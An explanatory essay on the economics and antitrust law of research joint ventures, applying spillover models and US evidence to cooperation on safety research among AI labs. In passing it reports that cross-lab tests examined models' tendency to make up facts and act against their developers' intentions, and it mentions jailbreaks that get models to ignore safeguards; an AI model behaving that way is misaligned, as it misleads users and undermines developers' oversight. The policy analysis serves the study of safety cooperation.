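# Research joint ventures and joint AI safety work: the economics of cooperative R&amp;D and the antitrust questions

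## What economic models say about rivals who share research

In a research joint venture (RJV), firms share the results of research, and often its cost, while still competing in the product market. Early examples include the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States and the Very Large-Scale Integration program in Japan. AI companies now face a similar choice about whether to cooperate on safety research.

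Economists became interested in research joint ventures because of spillovers. The spillover, written β, is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches a rival without payment, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Hinloopen (1998) explains in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* that spillovers weaken the motive to do research, because the innovator earns nothing from the benefit that others receive and because that benefit strengthens its competitors. Yet society gains when knowledge spreads. Firms that agree beforehand to split the cost and share the results might do the research and also spread the results, at least among themselves.

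These agreements raise antitrust concerns because competitors who meet to plan research can also fix prices or agree to do less research. US law has two main tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their reasons. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Economic models can inform that judgment by showing when joint research should lead to more research and lower prices, and when it should do the opposite.

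### The 1988 model

Much of the theory starts from one short paper. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, described two firms selling the same product. The price falls in a straight line as total output Q rises, so that price = a − bQ. Without research, each unit costs A to make. Research lowers that cost, and so does the part of the rival's research that leaks across. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore

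A − x₁ − βx₂

where x₁ is its own research and x₂ its rival's. The sum x₁ + βx₂ is firm 1's effective research: its own, plus the part of its rival's that reaches it. An amount of research x costs γx²/2, which means that each further cut in unit cost is dearer than the one before.

The firms choose research first. Then, knowing what both have achieved, each chooses its output while taking the other's output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. The way to solve such a game is backwards, from output to research. In the output stage firm 1 produces

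q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns bq₁², less what it spent on research.

The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. The 2β comes from the leak, which lowers firm 1's cost and so raises its output. The −1 comes from the fall in the rival's own cost, which leads the rival to expand and firm 1 to produce less. The two effects cancel when β is one half. A firm gains from its rival's research when β is above that value and loses when it is below.

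A firm that sets its research alone ignores all this. It counts only the return on its own profit, which is proportional to 2 − β. Firms that choose research jointly, so as to maximise their combined profit, add the effect on the partner, and (2 − β) + (2β − 1) comes to 1 + β. Working through the algebra gives, for each firm,

separate decisions: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint decisions: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

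Firms that decide jointly do more research than firms that decide separately exactly when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, when β exceeds 0.5. Output rises and falls with research, since firms with lower costs produce more. Below 0.5, firms do research partly to take sales from their rival, which is a loss to the pair, so partners who decide together do less of it.

With a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4, joint decisions cut each firm's research from 11.4 to 7.2 when β = 0.2, but raise it from 7.6 to 12.2 when β = 0.8. The table compares these figures with those under full collusion, in which the firms also fix output together, and with the social optimum, which maximises the sum of consumer surplus and profits.

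| | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 18.3 | 122.0 | 37.8 | 168.1 |
| Separate decisions | 11.4 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 75.8 |
| Joint research, separate output | 7.2 | 72.5 | 12.2 | 81.3 |
| Full collusion | 8.2 | 54.9 | 14.1 | 62.7 |

No private arrangement comes near the optimum. When spillovers are large, full collusion comes closest to it on research, because firms that face no competition keep more of the value of their research, but it is the furthest from it on output. Joint research with separate production comes closest to it on output, and this is the result people usually take from the paper.

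*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) originally reversed an inequality for small spillovers and ranked full collusion second on research, behind only the optimum. Their 1990 erratum corrects this. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that don't cooperate at all come closest to the optimum on both research and output. The corrected model is rather less favorable to cooperation than the 1988 text suggests.

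The results therefore depend heavily on β, and the erratum also sets out what determines it. Generic, early-stage research leaks more than applied development, which firms can more easily keep to themselves. Research on standardised products leaks more than research on differentiated ones. β also depends on the contract. Members of a venture learn more from each other than outsiders do, and β reaches 1 when they communicate perfectly and use everything they learn, for instance in a common laboratory. In these models, firms do research to lower their production costs, a motive that may fit AI safety research poorly.

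Firms will want to cooperate whether β is above or below 0.5. Partners can always choose the research levels they would have chosen separately, so deciding together cannot make them worse off. In the example at β = 0.2, joint decisions raise each firm's profit from 1,177 to 1,208 but reduce consumer surplus from 2,870 to 2,625. Firms' interest in a venture is therefore no evidence that the public gains from it. Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, reached the same conclusion in a more general model, with many firms and with competition in price as well as quantity. They inferred that policies to encourage cooperation are probably redundant. They also found that the 0.5 threshold is specific to the linear case with identical products. In general, the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and depends on the market.

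### Sharing results without sharing decisions

In the 1988 model the partners set their research budgets together but tell each other nothing extra, and β stays where it was. Real ventures usually exist in order to share results. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated the two choices as independent, which gives four arrangements:

- Separate research: each firm sets its own budget and shares nothing beyond what leaks.
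- R&D cartel: the firms set their budgets jointly to maximise joint profit, without necessarily sharing more results. This is the cooperation of the 1988 model.
- Competitive RJV: the firms share all results, but each sets its own budget.
- RJV cartel: the firms share all results and also set budgets jointly.

The running example extends to all four if full sharing is treated as β = 1. With a natural spillover of 0.2, the formulas give the following.

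| | Research per firm | Effective research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 11.4 | 13.6 | 75.8 | 1,177 |
| R&D cartel | 7.2 | 8.7 | 72.5 | 1,208 |
| Competitive RJV | 6.3 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 1,328 |
| RJV cartel | 14.3 | 28.6 | 85.7 | 1,429 |

In the competitive RJV, effective research is, surprisingly, lower than when the two firms worked apart, even though each firm now receives everything its rival discovers, five times the share it received before. The firms free ride because whatever one finds goes straight to its competitor. Research no longer gives a firm any lead, so each would rather let the other pay, and research per firm falls by nearly half. Setting budgets jointly removes the problem because the firms then count both partners' gains, and effective research more than doubles.

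*An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) had already found a version of this in a model where royalty-free cross-licensing, which lets rivals use each other's results without paying, lowers innovation. The strength of the free riding depends on how hard the firms compete in the product market.

The 1988 and 1992 models differ on how bad sharing alone is because they put the spillover in different places. In the 1988 model, firms' results spill over, so each firm gets its own cost reduction plus a share β of its rival's. In the 1992 model, the spillover is in effect money. A share β of the rival's research spending is added to the firm's own, and diminishing returns apply to the total.

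This difference is large at full sharing. In the table's competitive RJV, each firm spends about 78 on research and both get a cost reduction of 12.5. A single laboratory spending the combined 156 under the same cost formula would get a reduction of 8.8. The 1988 model thus assumes that two laboratories which tell each other everything achieve some 40 percent more than one laboratory with the same total budget. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, objected to these increasing returns and called the 1988 model "of questionable validity for large spillover values". The objection is stronger where both laboratories would have run much the same experiments than where they explore different approaches and the findings add up.

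If the spillovers are in money and everything else in the example stays the same, the ranking changes. Unit cost falls by 11.1 under separate research, 7.1 in the R&D cartel, 5.9 in the competitive RJV and 12.5 in the RJV cartel, so sharing without joint budgets is now the worst of the four. This agrees with the 1992 paper's general finding, as reported in Yang's *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* (2019), that effective research is lowest in the competitive RJV and highest in the RJV cartel. In Yang's own model, firms improve product quality instead of cutting costs, and results leak as in the 1988 model. Quality is then lowest in the R&D cartel when spillovers are weak and under separate research when they are strong.

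The RJV cartel ranks first in every case. It is much less certain where the competitive RJV ranks and whether the public should want one. In the model where research results leak, moving from separate research to a competitive RJV raises the sum of consumer surplus and profits from 5,223 to 5,469. Consumers lose a little, but the firms save far more by not paying twice for research. Hinloopen makes the general point that when sharing removes duplication, lower research spending need not mean less effective research. In the model where research money leaks, however, the same move lowers the total from 5,075 to 4,913. A court or agency judging a pure sharing agreement could therefore reach either answer using a respectable model.

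Another difficulty with sharing alone is that the firms may not do it. *Disclosure Policy, and Competition and Cartelization in R&D* (2004) describes a model in which firms choose how much to reveal. They reveal everything if they set their research budgets jointly and nothing if they set them separately. In this model, the members of a competitive RJV don't want to share their research and will do so only if a contract requires it.

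Such contracts are hard to write because nobody can describe in advance what a laboratory will find. Ferrett and Poyago-Theotoky, in *Horizontal Agreements and R&D Complementarities*, point out that a court may therefore be unable to tell whether a partner has held something back. In their model the contract holds only with some probability, and when it fails each firm keeps its results to itself. They cite the oil companies BP and ARCO, which told the US Federal Trade Commission that more than twenty years of contractual experiments had failed to bring them the benefits of pooling information about one Alaskan oil field. The Commission approved their merger in 2000, partly for that reason. Still, firms in the model always do at least as well in an RJV as with no agreement, because a failed contract leaves them where they would have been without one.

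### One venture or two

Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting a single industry-wide RJV cartel into several competing ones lowers product prices in some circumstances. In those circumstances, exactly two is the best number.

The linear example shows roughly when this happens. A venture that includes every firm has no outside rival to take sales from, so it does research only to lower costs across the industry. Two ventures also compete for customers, which gives each a second reason to do research, but each loses part of what the other finds. With n identical firms and spillovers in money, the extra rivalry outweighs the lost sharing when n(1 − β) is greater than 2, where β is the spillover between the two ventures. Two firms can never meet that condition. Four firms meet it easily at β = 0.2. With the same demand and research costs as before,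 a single venture lowers unit cost by 8.7, while two ventures of two firms lower it by 11.6. With more than two ventures, each group is too small, and the lost sharing outweighs the extra rivalry.

The argument for one industry-wide venture is strongest when there are few firms or when results would leak between rival ventures anyway. Tesoriere (2015), in *Competing R&D joint ventures in Cournot oligopoly with spillovers*, found less clear-cut results for competition between R&D cartels. The effect depends on whether cooperation brings synergies and on whether one counts only consumers' welfare or firms' as well.

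Hinloopen adds two reasons for caution about a venture that includes every firm, which these calculations leave out. Its members could settle on technical standards that shut out newcomers. And where only the first successful innovator will make money, the existing firms may decide together not to pursue the innovation. The calculations also omit two benefits of cooperation. Partners can afford larger projects than any of them could alone, and they can take on riskier ones because they share the loss.

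### The assumption that firms still compete

All the favourable results above assume that firms which cooperate on research still compete on price and output. In the example, at β = 0.8, firms that decide separately achieve 66 percent of the welfare available at the social optimum, and joint research raises this to 72 percent. If the firms then cooperate on output too, welfare falls to 61 percent, which is lower than if they had never cooperated.

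That order does not always hold. When research is cheaper (γ = 2.5) and results leak completely, separate decisions achieve 25 percent of the optimum, joint research 35 percent and full collusion 31 percent. Even full collusion beats separate decisions here, because firms that decide separately do so little research. Leahy and Neary ran simulations with research equally cheap and found that, when spillovers are high, joint research leaves welfare only slightly above its level under full collusion. They concluded that the case for encouraging joint research is much weaker than earlier work had suggested.

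Research partners can extend their cooperation to pricing and sales. Hinloopen notes that they meet regularly and legally, which makes side payments easier to arrange, and a firm that has cooperated well in research looks like a promising partner for fixing prices. Partners also have a commercial reason to work together beyond the laboratory, since research that is going to sell needs close contact with the people who sell it. The models assume that partners keep competing, so only the record of actual ventures can show how often that competition breaks down.

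## What happened in ventures formed under the 1984 Act

Congress became interested in research joint ventures largely because of Japan. *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992) records that House subcommittees held hearings in 1983 on Japanese technological advances and on joint research as a possible American response. Some people also believed that antitrust law frightened American firms away from working together. Congress didn't quite endorse this belief, saying only, in the findings of the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993, that people may have mistakenly seen the antitrust laws as an obstacle and that clarifying them would be useful.

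The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 was the first such clarification. It doesn't exempt joint research from antitrust law. As amended, it requires courts to judge a joint venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff can't win merely by proving that competitors had a research agreement. This applies whether or not the venture has notified the government.

A venture that notifies the government also limits what it can lose in a civil suit. A plaintiff who wins an ordinary antitrust suit collects three times the damage suffered, but one who wins against a notified venture collects only the actual damage, plus interest and legal costs, as long as the notice covered the conduct.

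The filing procedure is simple and does not require the agencies' approval. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, the members send the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission their names and the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential. Members must report any change in membership within 90 days.

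The definition of a joint venture covers experiments, theoretical work, the testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information. It excludes a good deal:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices or marketing, unless the venture reasonably requires it;
- agreeing on how members will market or distribute their own products;
- dividing up a market with a competitor;
- restricting members' other research, or the sale and licensing of inventions made outside the venture, unless this is needed to stop members misusing each other's proprietary information or the venture's results.

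Partners who do any of these things lose the Act's protection for that conduct. The 1993 amendments extended the Act to joint production. In 2004 Congress extended it to organisations that develop voluntary technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

### Whether joint research saved money or raised spending

The best-known American venture of the period is SEMATECH, which fourteen semiconductor manufacturers formed in 1987 to improve their production technology. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined whether SEMATECH raised its members' research spending, by committing them to work that each would otherwise have left to the others, or lowered it, by sparing them from repeating each other's work. Comparing members with other American semiconductor firms, they found that SEMATECH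 reduced its members' research spending by roughly $300 million a year.

They took this as a sign of less duplication. That may well be right, but free riding would also reduce spending, as it does in the competitive RJV of the 1988 model. Spending figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. If firms did save money by sharing research, the subsidy is harder to defend, because they have a reason to pay for the venture themselves.

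In Japan, joint research seems to have raised firms' research spending. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) uses firm-level data on research spending and patents to study government-sponsored consortia. Participating firms often spent more on research and also got more from it. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other and when the project concentrated on basic research. The paper found weaker evidence that consortia did worse when members competed closely in the product market. These findings roughly match the models' predictions. But the government sponsored these consortia, so the results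 don't show how much firms would have achieved without public money.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) examined ventures registered under the 1984 Act and found that firms joining ventures with none of their direct competitors increased their research spending.

Firms choose whether to join a venture, and all of these comparisons have to account for that. In the data Duso and colleagues used, members of registered ventures spent an average of $144 million a year on research, and non-members spent $2.6 million. A simple comparison of the two groups would mostly reflect the difference between large, inventive companies and other firms.

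Firms also choose their partners. Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues (2002), in *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures*, studied ventures in Eureka, a European research programme, and found that the pairs of firms in them mostly made competing products. They suggest that firms with complementary products gain from sharing their findings anyway, so they need a formal venture less than competitors, who won't share without one. The firms with the most to gain from a research agreement may therefore be the ones that could also gain from fixing prices.

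### How research partners could come to fix prices

A price-fixing agreement is illegal, so no court will enforce it, and each member can make a quick profit by undercutting the others. It lasts only if the members expect to lose more later than they gain by cheating now. Martin (1995) showed that a research agreement adds to that later loss, because the partners can end it when somebody cheats on price (summarised in Cabral 2000, *R&D cooperation and product market competition*).

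Suppose two firms split a monopoly profit of 100 a year. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole 100 for one year, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Cheating pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. If a research agreement is worth another 25 a year to each firm, and cheating ends that too, the threshold falls to 40 cents. Firms that value next year's dollar at between 40 and 50 cents can therefore keep a price agreement only if they also have the research agreement.

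Cabral looked at the opposite case, in which the research agreement is the one that needs support. Two firms sell the same product and work on an improvement that both will be able to use. Neither can see how hard the other is working, so each is tempted to free ride. Let effort cost each firm 1 per period, let α be the chance of success when both work and β the chance when only one does, and let δ be the value today of a dollar next period. Both firms keep working only if the discovery would raise each firm's profit per period by at least

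[1 − δ(1 − β)] / [δ(α − β)]

With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, this comes to 0.53. If monopoly pricing earns each firm 2.0 now and would earn it 2.4 after the discovery, the gain is only 0.4 and both will shirk. If they instead cut prices until each earns 1.87 now, the gain rises to 0.53 and both have a reason to work. Once they succeed, they return to monopoly prices. Cooperation on research therefore lowers prices for a while, even though the firms could have sustained monopoly prices throughout.

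The model can also give the opposite result. Some innovations make a price war less painful for firms, for example by increasing demand so much that every firm can sell all it can make. The threat of a price war then no longer deters cheating, and the partners may deliberately slow their research to preserve their price agreement. Customers then pay high prices and wait longer for the better product.

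Duso and colleagues also mention theoretical work in which sharing results makes firms' costs more alike, which makes a price agreement more stable. In theory, then, joint research could help a cartel in several ways and could lower prices in at least one.

### Whether ventures helped firms collude

Research partners have been accused of fixing prices. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, cites a 1990 appeals court ruling about six major oil companies that belonged to overlapping research ventures. There was evidence that they had shared price information through direct contacts, press releases and price postings. The court decided only that a jury could infer an agreement from the evidence, so Duso and colleagues go too far when they call the companies guilty. The litigation began in the 1970s, so ventures registered under the 1984 Act can't have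 caused the conduct at issue.

The memory chip cartel is a clearer case. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided punishment by reporting the cartel. Sovinsky notes that these companies had been in various research ventures, including SEMATECH. But large firms in such industries belong to so many ventures that almost any cartel would include research partners. For example, Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco were each in more than 70 ventures.

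Court cases also leave out undetected cartels, so Sovinsky asked whether firms joined fewer ventures when collusion became riskier. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme much more generous. The first company to confess to a cartel, and its employees, would now automatically escape prosecution if no investigation had begun. From 1994 individuals could also confess on their own. Leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. These changes did not affect the value of joint research, so firms that joined ventures purely for the research had no reason to join fewer of them.

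Sovinsky matched ventures registered between 1986 and 2001 to publicly traded companies and estimated how likely each company was to join each venture open to it. The estimates account for the company's size, its cash, its other ventures and the effect it could expect joining to have on its own research spending. Sovinsky concentrated on three industries where rivals often shared ventures and which had a history of antitrust suits.

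| Industry | Average fall in the probability of joining | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |
| All industries pooled | n/a | 1.5–4% |

In computer and electronics manufacturing as a whole, a firm had about a 1.1 percent chance of joining a given venture in a given year, and the new policy cut that to about 0.8 percent. The chance fell most among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, by 57 to 90 percent. The petroleum results are statistically weaker, partly because the data leave out the large state-owned producers.

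Some checks support the collusion explanation. When Sovinsky reran the analysis as if the policy had changed in one of the surrounding years, the effect disappeared in nearly every market. The new policy also had no significant effect on firms' research spending or patents, so a general cutback in research doesn't explain the fall. And Congress extended the Act to production in the same year, which should have made ventures more attractive.

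Still, the policy changed for every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. The dot-com boom and the upheaval in telecommunications came at about the same time, and Sovinsky says that the study can't fully control for them. In the table's estimates, the change is dated to 1993 for telecommunications but to after the 1994 revision for the other two industries, because that is when firms in each appeared to respond. Choosing the dates this way makes a fall easier to find. A fall may also have an innocent explanation, since a firm with no plan to fix prices may decide, when prosecutions become more common, that regular meetings with its competitors aren't worth the legal risk.

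The pooled figure is the best guide to ventures in general, and it is at most about a tenth of the other figures. Even for ventures among direct rivals, it is only 2 to 5.5 percent. If these figures do reflect collusion, the motive to collude mattered a lot in a few industries with a record of price fixing and very little elsewhere.

Duso and colleagues instead used market shares to study the 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. If partners cut their costs, they should expand and win customers from firms outside the venture. If they collude, they restrict output to raise the price, and outsiders pick up some of the lost sales. For example, suppose six identical firms have no production costs and face the demand curve p = 100 − Q. If all six compete separately, any five of them hold 83 percent of the market and the price is 14. If those five collude, the price rises to 33 and their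 share falls to 50 percent, but their combined profit rises from 1,020 to 1,111.

Firms in ventures without direct competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, with a standard error of 2.0 points. In ventures that included direct competitors, the average change was close to zero. Duso and colleagues found losses when they counted all the competitors a firm met across its ventures. Firms in the largest quarter of these networks lost 2.8 points, from an average share of 16 percent. Those in medium-sized networks lost 0.9 points, and those in small ones showed no significant change. Duso and colleagues estimate that firms begin to lose market share when their network includes about 18 percent of their direct competitors.

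That threshold is surprisingly low, because with identical firms and a straight demand curve, as in the example, restricting output is profitable only when about four fifths of the industry takes part. A smaller group loses more from selling less than it gains from the higher price. An 18 percent network could still profit if it contained the industry's biggest firms, or if firms competed on price rather than quantity.

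Free riding could also explain a falling market share, because members of a venture that produces little research will fall behind. Duso and colleagues checked whether large networks are simply inefficient and found that large networks of non-competitors gained market share. But non-competitors have much less reason to free ride. The estimates hold research spending constant, which addresses part of the problem, but they don't account for firms that keep their best people and results out of the venture. The version published in 2014 is less favourable to ventures among rivals. According to Sovinsky, their members lost market share on average, not only in large networks.

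Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of self-selection because the experimenter decides who is allowed to cooperate. In *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?*, Suetens (2008) had subjects act as firms in a duopoly. Cooperation in research made price collusion easier, a result that both Duso and colleagues and Sovinsky cite in support of their own. This is the most direct evidence that research cooperation leads to price collusion, but it shows little about how often that happens in business, since subjects who agree on a price in a laboratory don't risk a fine or a prison sentence.

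## Joint safety research among AI companies

The chipmakers, oil companies and Japanese manufacturers in those ventures hoped to profit from what they found. AI companies can expect less profit from safety research. If a company learns how to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, it avoids some lawsuits and bad publicity, but most of the benefit goes to the people the weapon would have killed, few of whom are its customers.

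Writers on AI policy became interested in cooperation because of concerns about competition rather than spillovers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which developers would all be better off cooperating but each believes it does better by defecting. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, shares this concern and examines what frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, could do about it together.

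### Proposed forms of cooperation

Most of Felstead's proposals fall under three headings:

- Joint testing. Labs would write standard safety tests together and try to break each other's models, which people in the field call red-teaming. A lab's own testers have blind spots, and standard tests would make the results comparable.
- Information sharing. Labs would exchange alignment methods (ways of making a model do what its developers intend), measures of safety and good practices. They would also tell each other about accidents and near misses, so that each need not repeat the others' mistakes.
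- Pooled resources. Labs would share computing power for safety work and build some models together purely for testing. This would help smaller labs, and it would protect safety work when a company is short of computing power.

Felstead also suggests common technical standards and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Pauses restrict output, so they raise much harder legal questions than joint research does.

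In the terms of the 1992 paper, information sharing with separate budgets is a competitive RJV. Pooled computing is closer to an RJV cartel, because the partners have to agree on how much each will contribute. Felstead leaves the details of any contract to later work, but they matter a lot for pooled computing, because a lab could contribute to the pool and cut its own safety computing by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged.

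### What the companies have done

The longest-running arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that started in July 2023. Its first members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2024, it announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup.

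The Forum's early members and some philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The fund made its first grants in April 2024 and was still adding grantees in December 2025. It is the clearest case of these companies pooling research money, but it is small compared with SEMATECH, which received about ten times as much every year from the US government alone. Because the money goes to outside researchers, the fund doesn't commit any lab to doing a set amount of research itself.

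In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

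The members share some information, although sharing is voluntary and the 2004 model of disclosure predicts that firms with separate budgets will reveal nothing in that case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

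The most likely explanation is that this information has little commercial value. A lab loses few sales by warning a rival about a jailbreak, and the same jailbreak may work on both companies' models. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, because a lab that reports what its newest model can do also reveals its progress to rivals.

The agreement's achievements are hard to judge because the Forum gives no figures and, as Felstead notes, the public knows very little about how the sharing works. Some members may contribute most of the information while others mainly receive it. Members also avoid some subjects. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified in 2026 that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' outputs.

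In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the aim was to find problems that each company's own tests may have missed. The tests covered the models' tendency to make up facts and to act against their developers' intentions. Both companies wrote about the exercise on their blogs, so other developers could learn from it too.

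Rivals have good reason to look hard for each other's faults. But when the companies tested each other's models, they did less than the joint testing Felstead proposes, because each company brought its own tests and applied them only to models the public could already use. Customers were therefore already exposed to any dangerous fault the companies found. A later article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is a guess, and ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

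In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, said the work had been going on for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane's remarks don't make clear whether the three companies were sharing research or only discussing policy.

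Some of that work may have concerned a new standards body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch one by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

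The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a separate set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to dates for five steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board-level review. None of the five steps involves shared research. An auditor who worked for several labs might apply lessons from one to another,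 but the companies haven't promised to use the same auditor.

The table sets these cases against the four arrangements of 1992. It leaves out the work Lehane described, which is too vague to classify.

| | What the companies pool | Who sets research budgets | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information sharing | Three categories of risk information | Each company | Competitive RJV, narrow in scope |
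| AI Safety Fund | Money for outside researchers | The contributors, for the fund only | RJV cartel, on a very small scale |
| 2025 tests | Results of tests on released models | Each company | Competitive RJV, for a single exercise |
| Planned standards body | Rules for testing and reporting | Each company | Separate research, with common standards |
| White House Accord | No research | Each company | Separate research |

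Apart from the small fund, the companies set their research budgets separately. The 1988 model predicts free riding when firms budget separately but share everything. These companies share far less, so any free riding should be mild. The prediction is also about cost-cutting research and may not apply to safety research.

### A simple model of safety research

A small model helps here. It is only an illustration, not a published result, and the numbers in it are invented.

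Two labs do amounts s₁ and s₂ of safety research. Lab 1's effective safety research is s₁ + βs₂. Each unit of a lab's effective research is worth v to that lab and h to outsiders. Doing an amount s of research costs a lab s²/2.

A lab that decides alone maximises

v(s₁ + βs₂) − s₁²/2

and stops when one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Labs that decide together also count what each one's research does for the other, and the social optimum counts outsiders as well. Research per lab is then

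separate decisions: s = v

joint decisions: s = v(1 + β)

social optimum: s = (v + h)(1 + β)

Suppose outsiders receive nine tenths of the benefit (v = 1 and h = 9) and β = 0.8. The amount of research is 1 under separate decisions, 1.8 under joint decisions and 18 at the optimum. Cooperation nearly doubles research but still leaves it at a tenth of the optimum. Separate decisions achieve 11 percent of the available welfare, measured as everybody's benefits minus the cost of the research, and joint decisions achieve 19 percent. Cooperating labs take account of the spillover between themselves, but they have no reason to take account of the much larger spillover to everybody else.

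Pollution is the nearest familiar parallel. A factory that invents a cleaner process mainly helps its neighbours, so it has little reason to look for one until a tax or a regulation makes it pay for the damage. If the law made each lab count the harm to outsiders as its own, labs deciding separately would do 10 units of research and labs deciding together would do 18, the optimum. In this example, liability increases research far more than cooperation does. It also raises the gain from cooperation from 0.8 units of research to 8. Real liability would fall short of this, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

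A binding safety standard could also replace a joint budget. A standards body that required 1.8 units from each lab would produce the same result as joint decisions. However, 1.8 units also maximises the labs' combined profit, so a body that the labs control has no financial reason to require more. A government could require more, so it matters that the planned standards body would no longer have federal oversight.

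### When labs compete on safety

So far the model assumes that one lab's safety does its rival no harm. But a safer product may win customers. Suppose that each unit of a lab's effective research also costs its rival w in lost business. Research per lab becomes

separate decisions: s = v − βw

joint decisions: s = (v − w)(1 + β)

Joint decisions now raise research only when β is greater than w/v, the share of a lab's gain from safety that comes at its rival's expense. If half the gain comes at the rival's expense, the threshold is 0.5, the same as in the 1988 model.

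The next table applies this to all four arrangements, with v = 1 and a natural spillover of 0.8, and again treats full sharing as β = 1.

| | Research, w = 0 | Effective research, w = 0 | Research, w = 0.5 | Effective research, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| R&D cartel | 1.8 | 3.24 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Competitive RJV | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| RJV cartel | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

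When safety wins no customers, sharing research without joint budgets does no harm, because each lab does as much research as before and learns more from the other. When half of a lab's gain from safety comes at its rival's expense, the same sharing lowers effective research slightly, from 1.08 to 1.0. So on these assumptions, sharing leads labs to do less research only because they compete. They can safely share information that gives nobody a commercial edge, such as details of a jailbreak, without agreeing on budgets.

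The result depends on each additional unit of safety being worth the same to a lab. A lab that wants only to pass an audit will do less research whenever it receives more from others, whether or not safety attracts customers. The audit standard then determines how safe its models are, and sharing only lowers the cost of meeting it.

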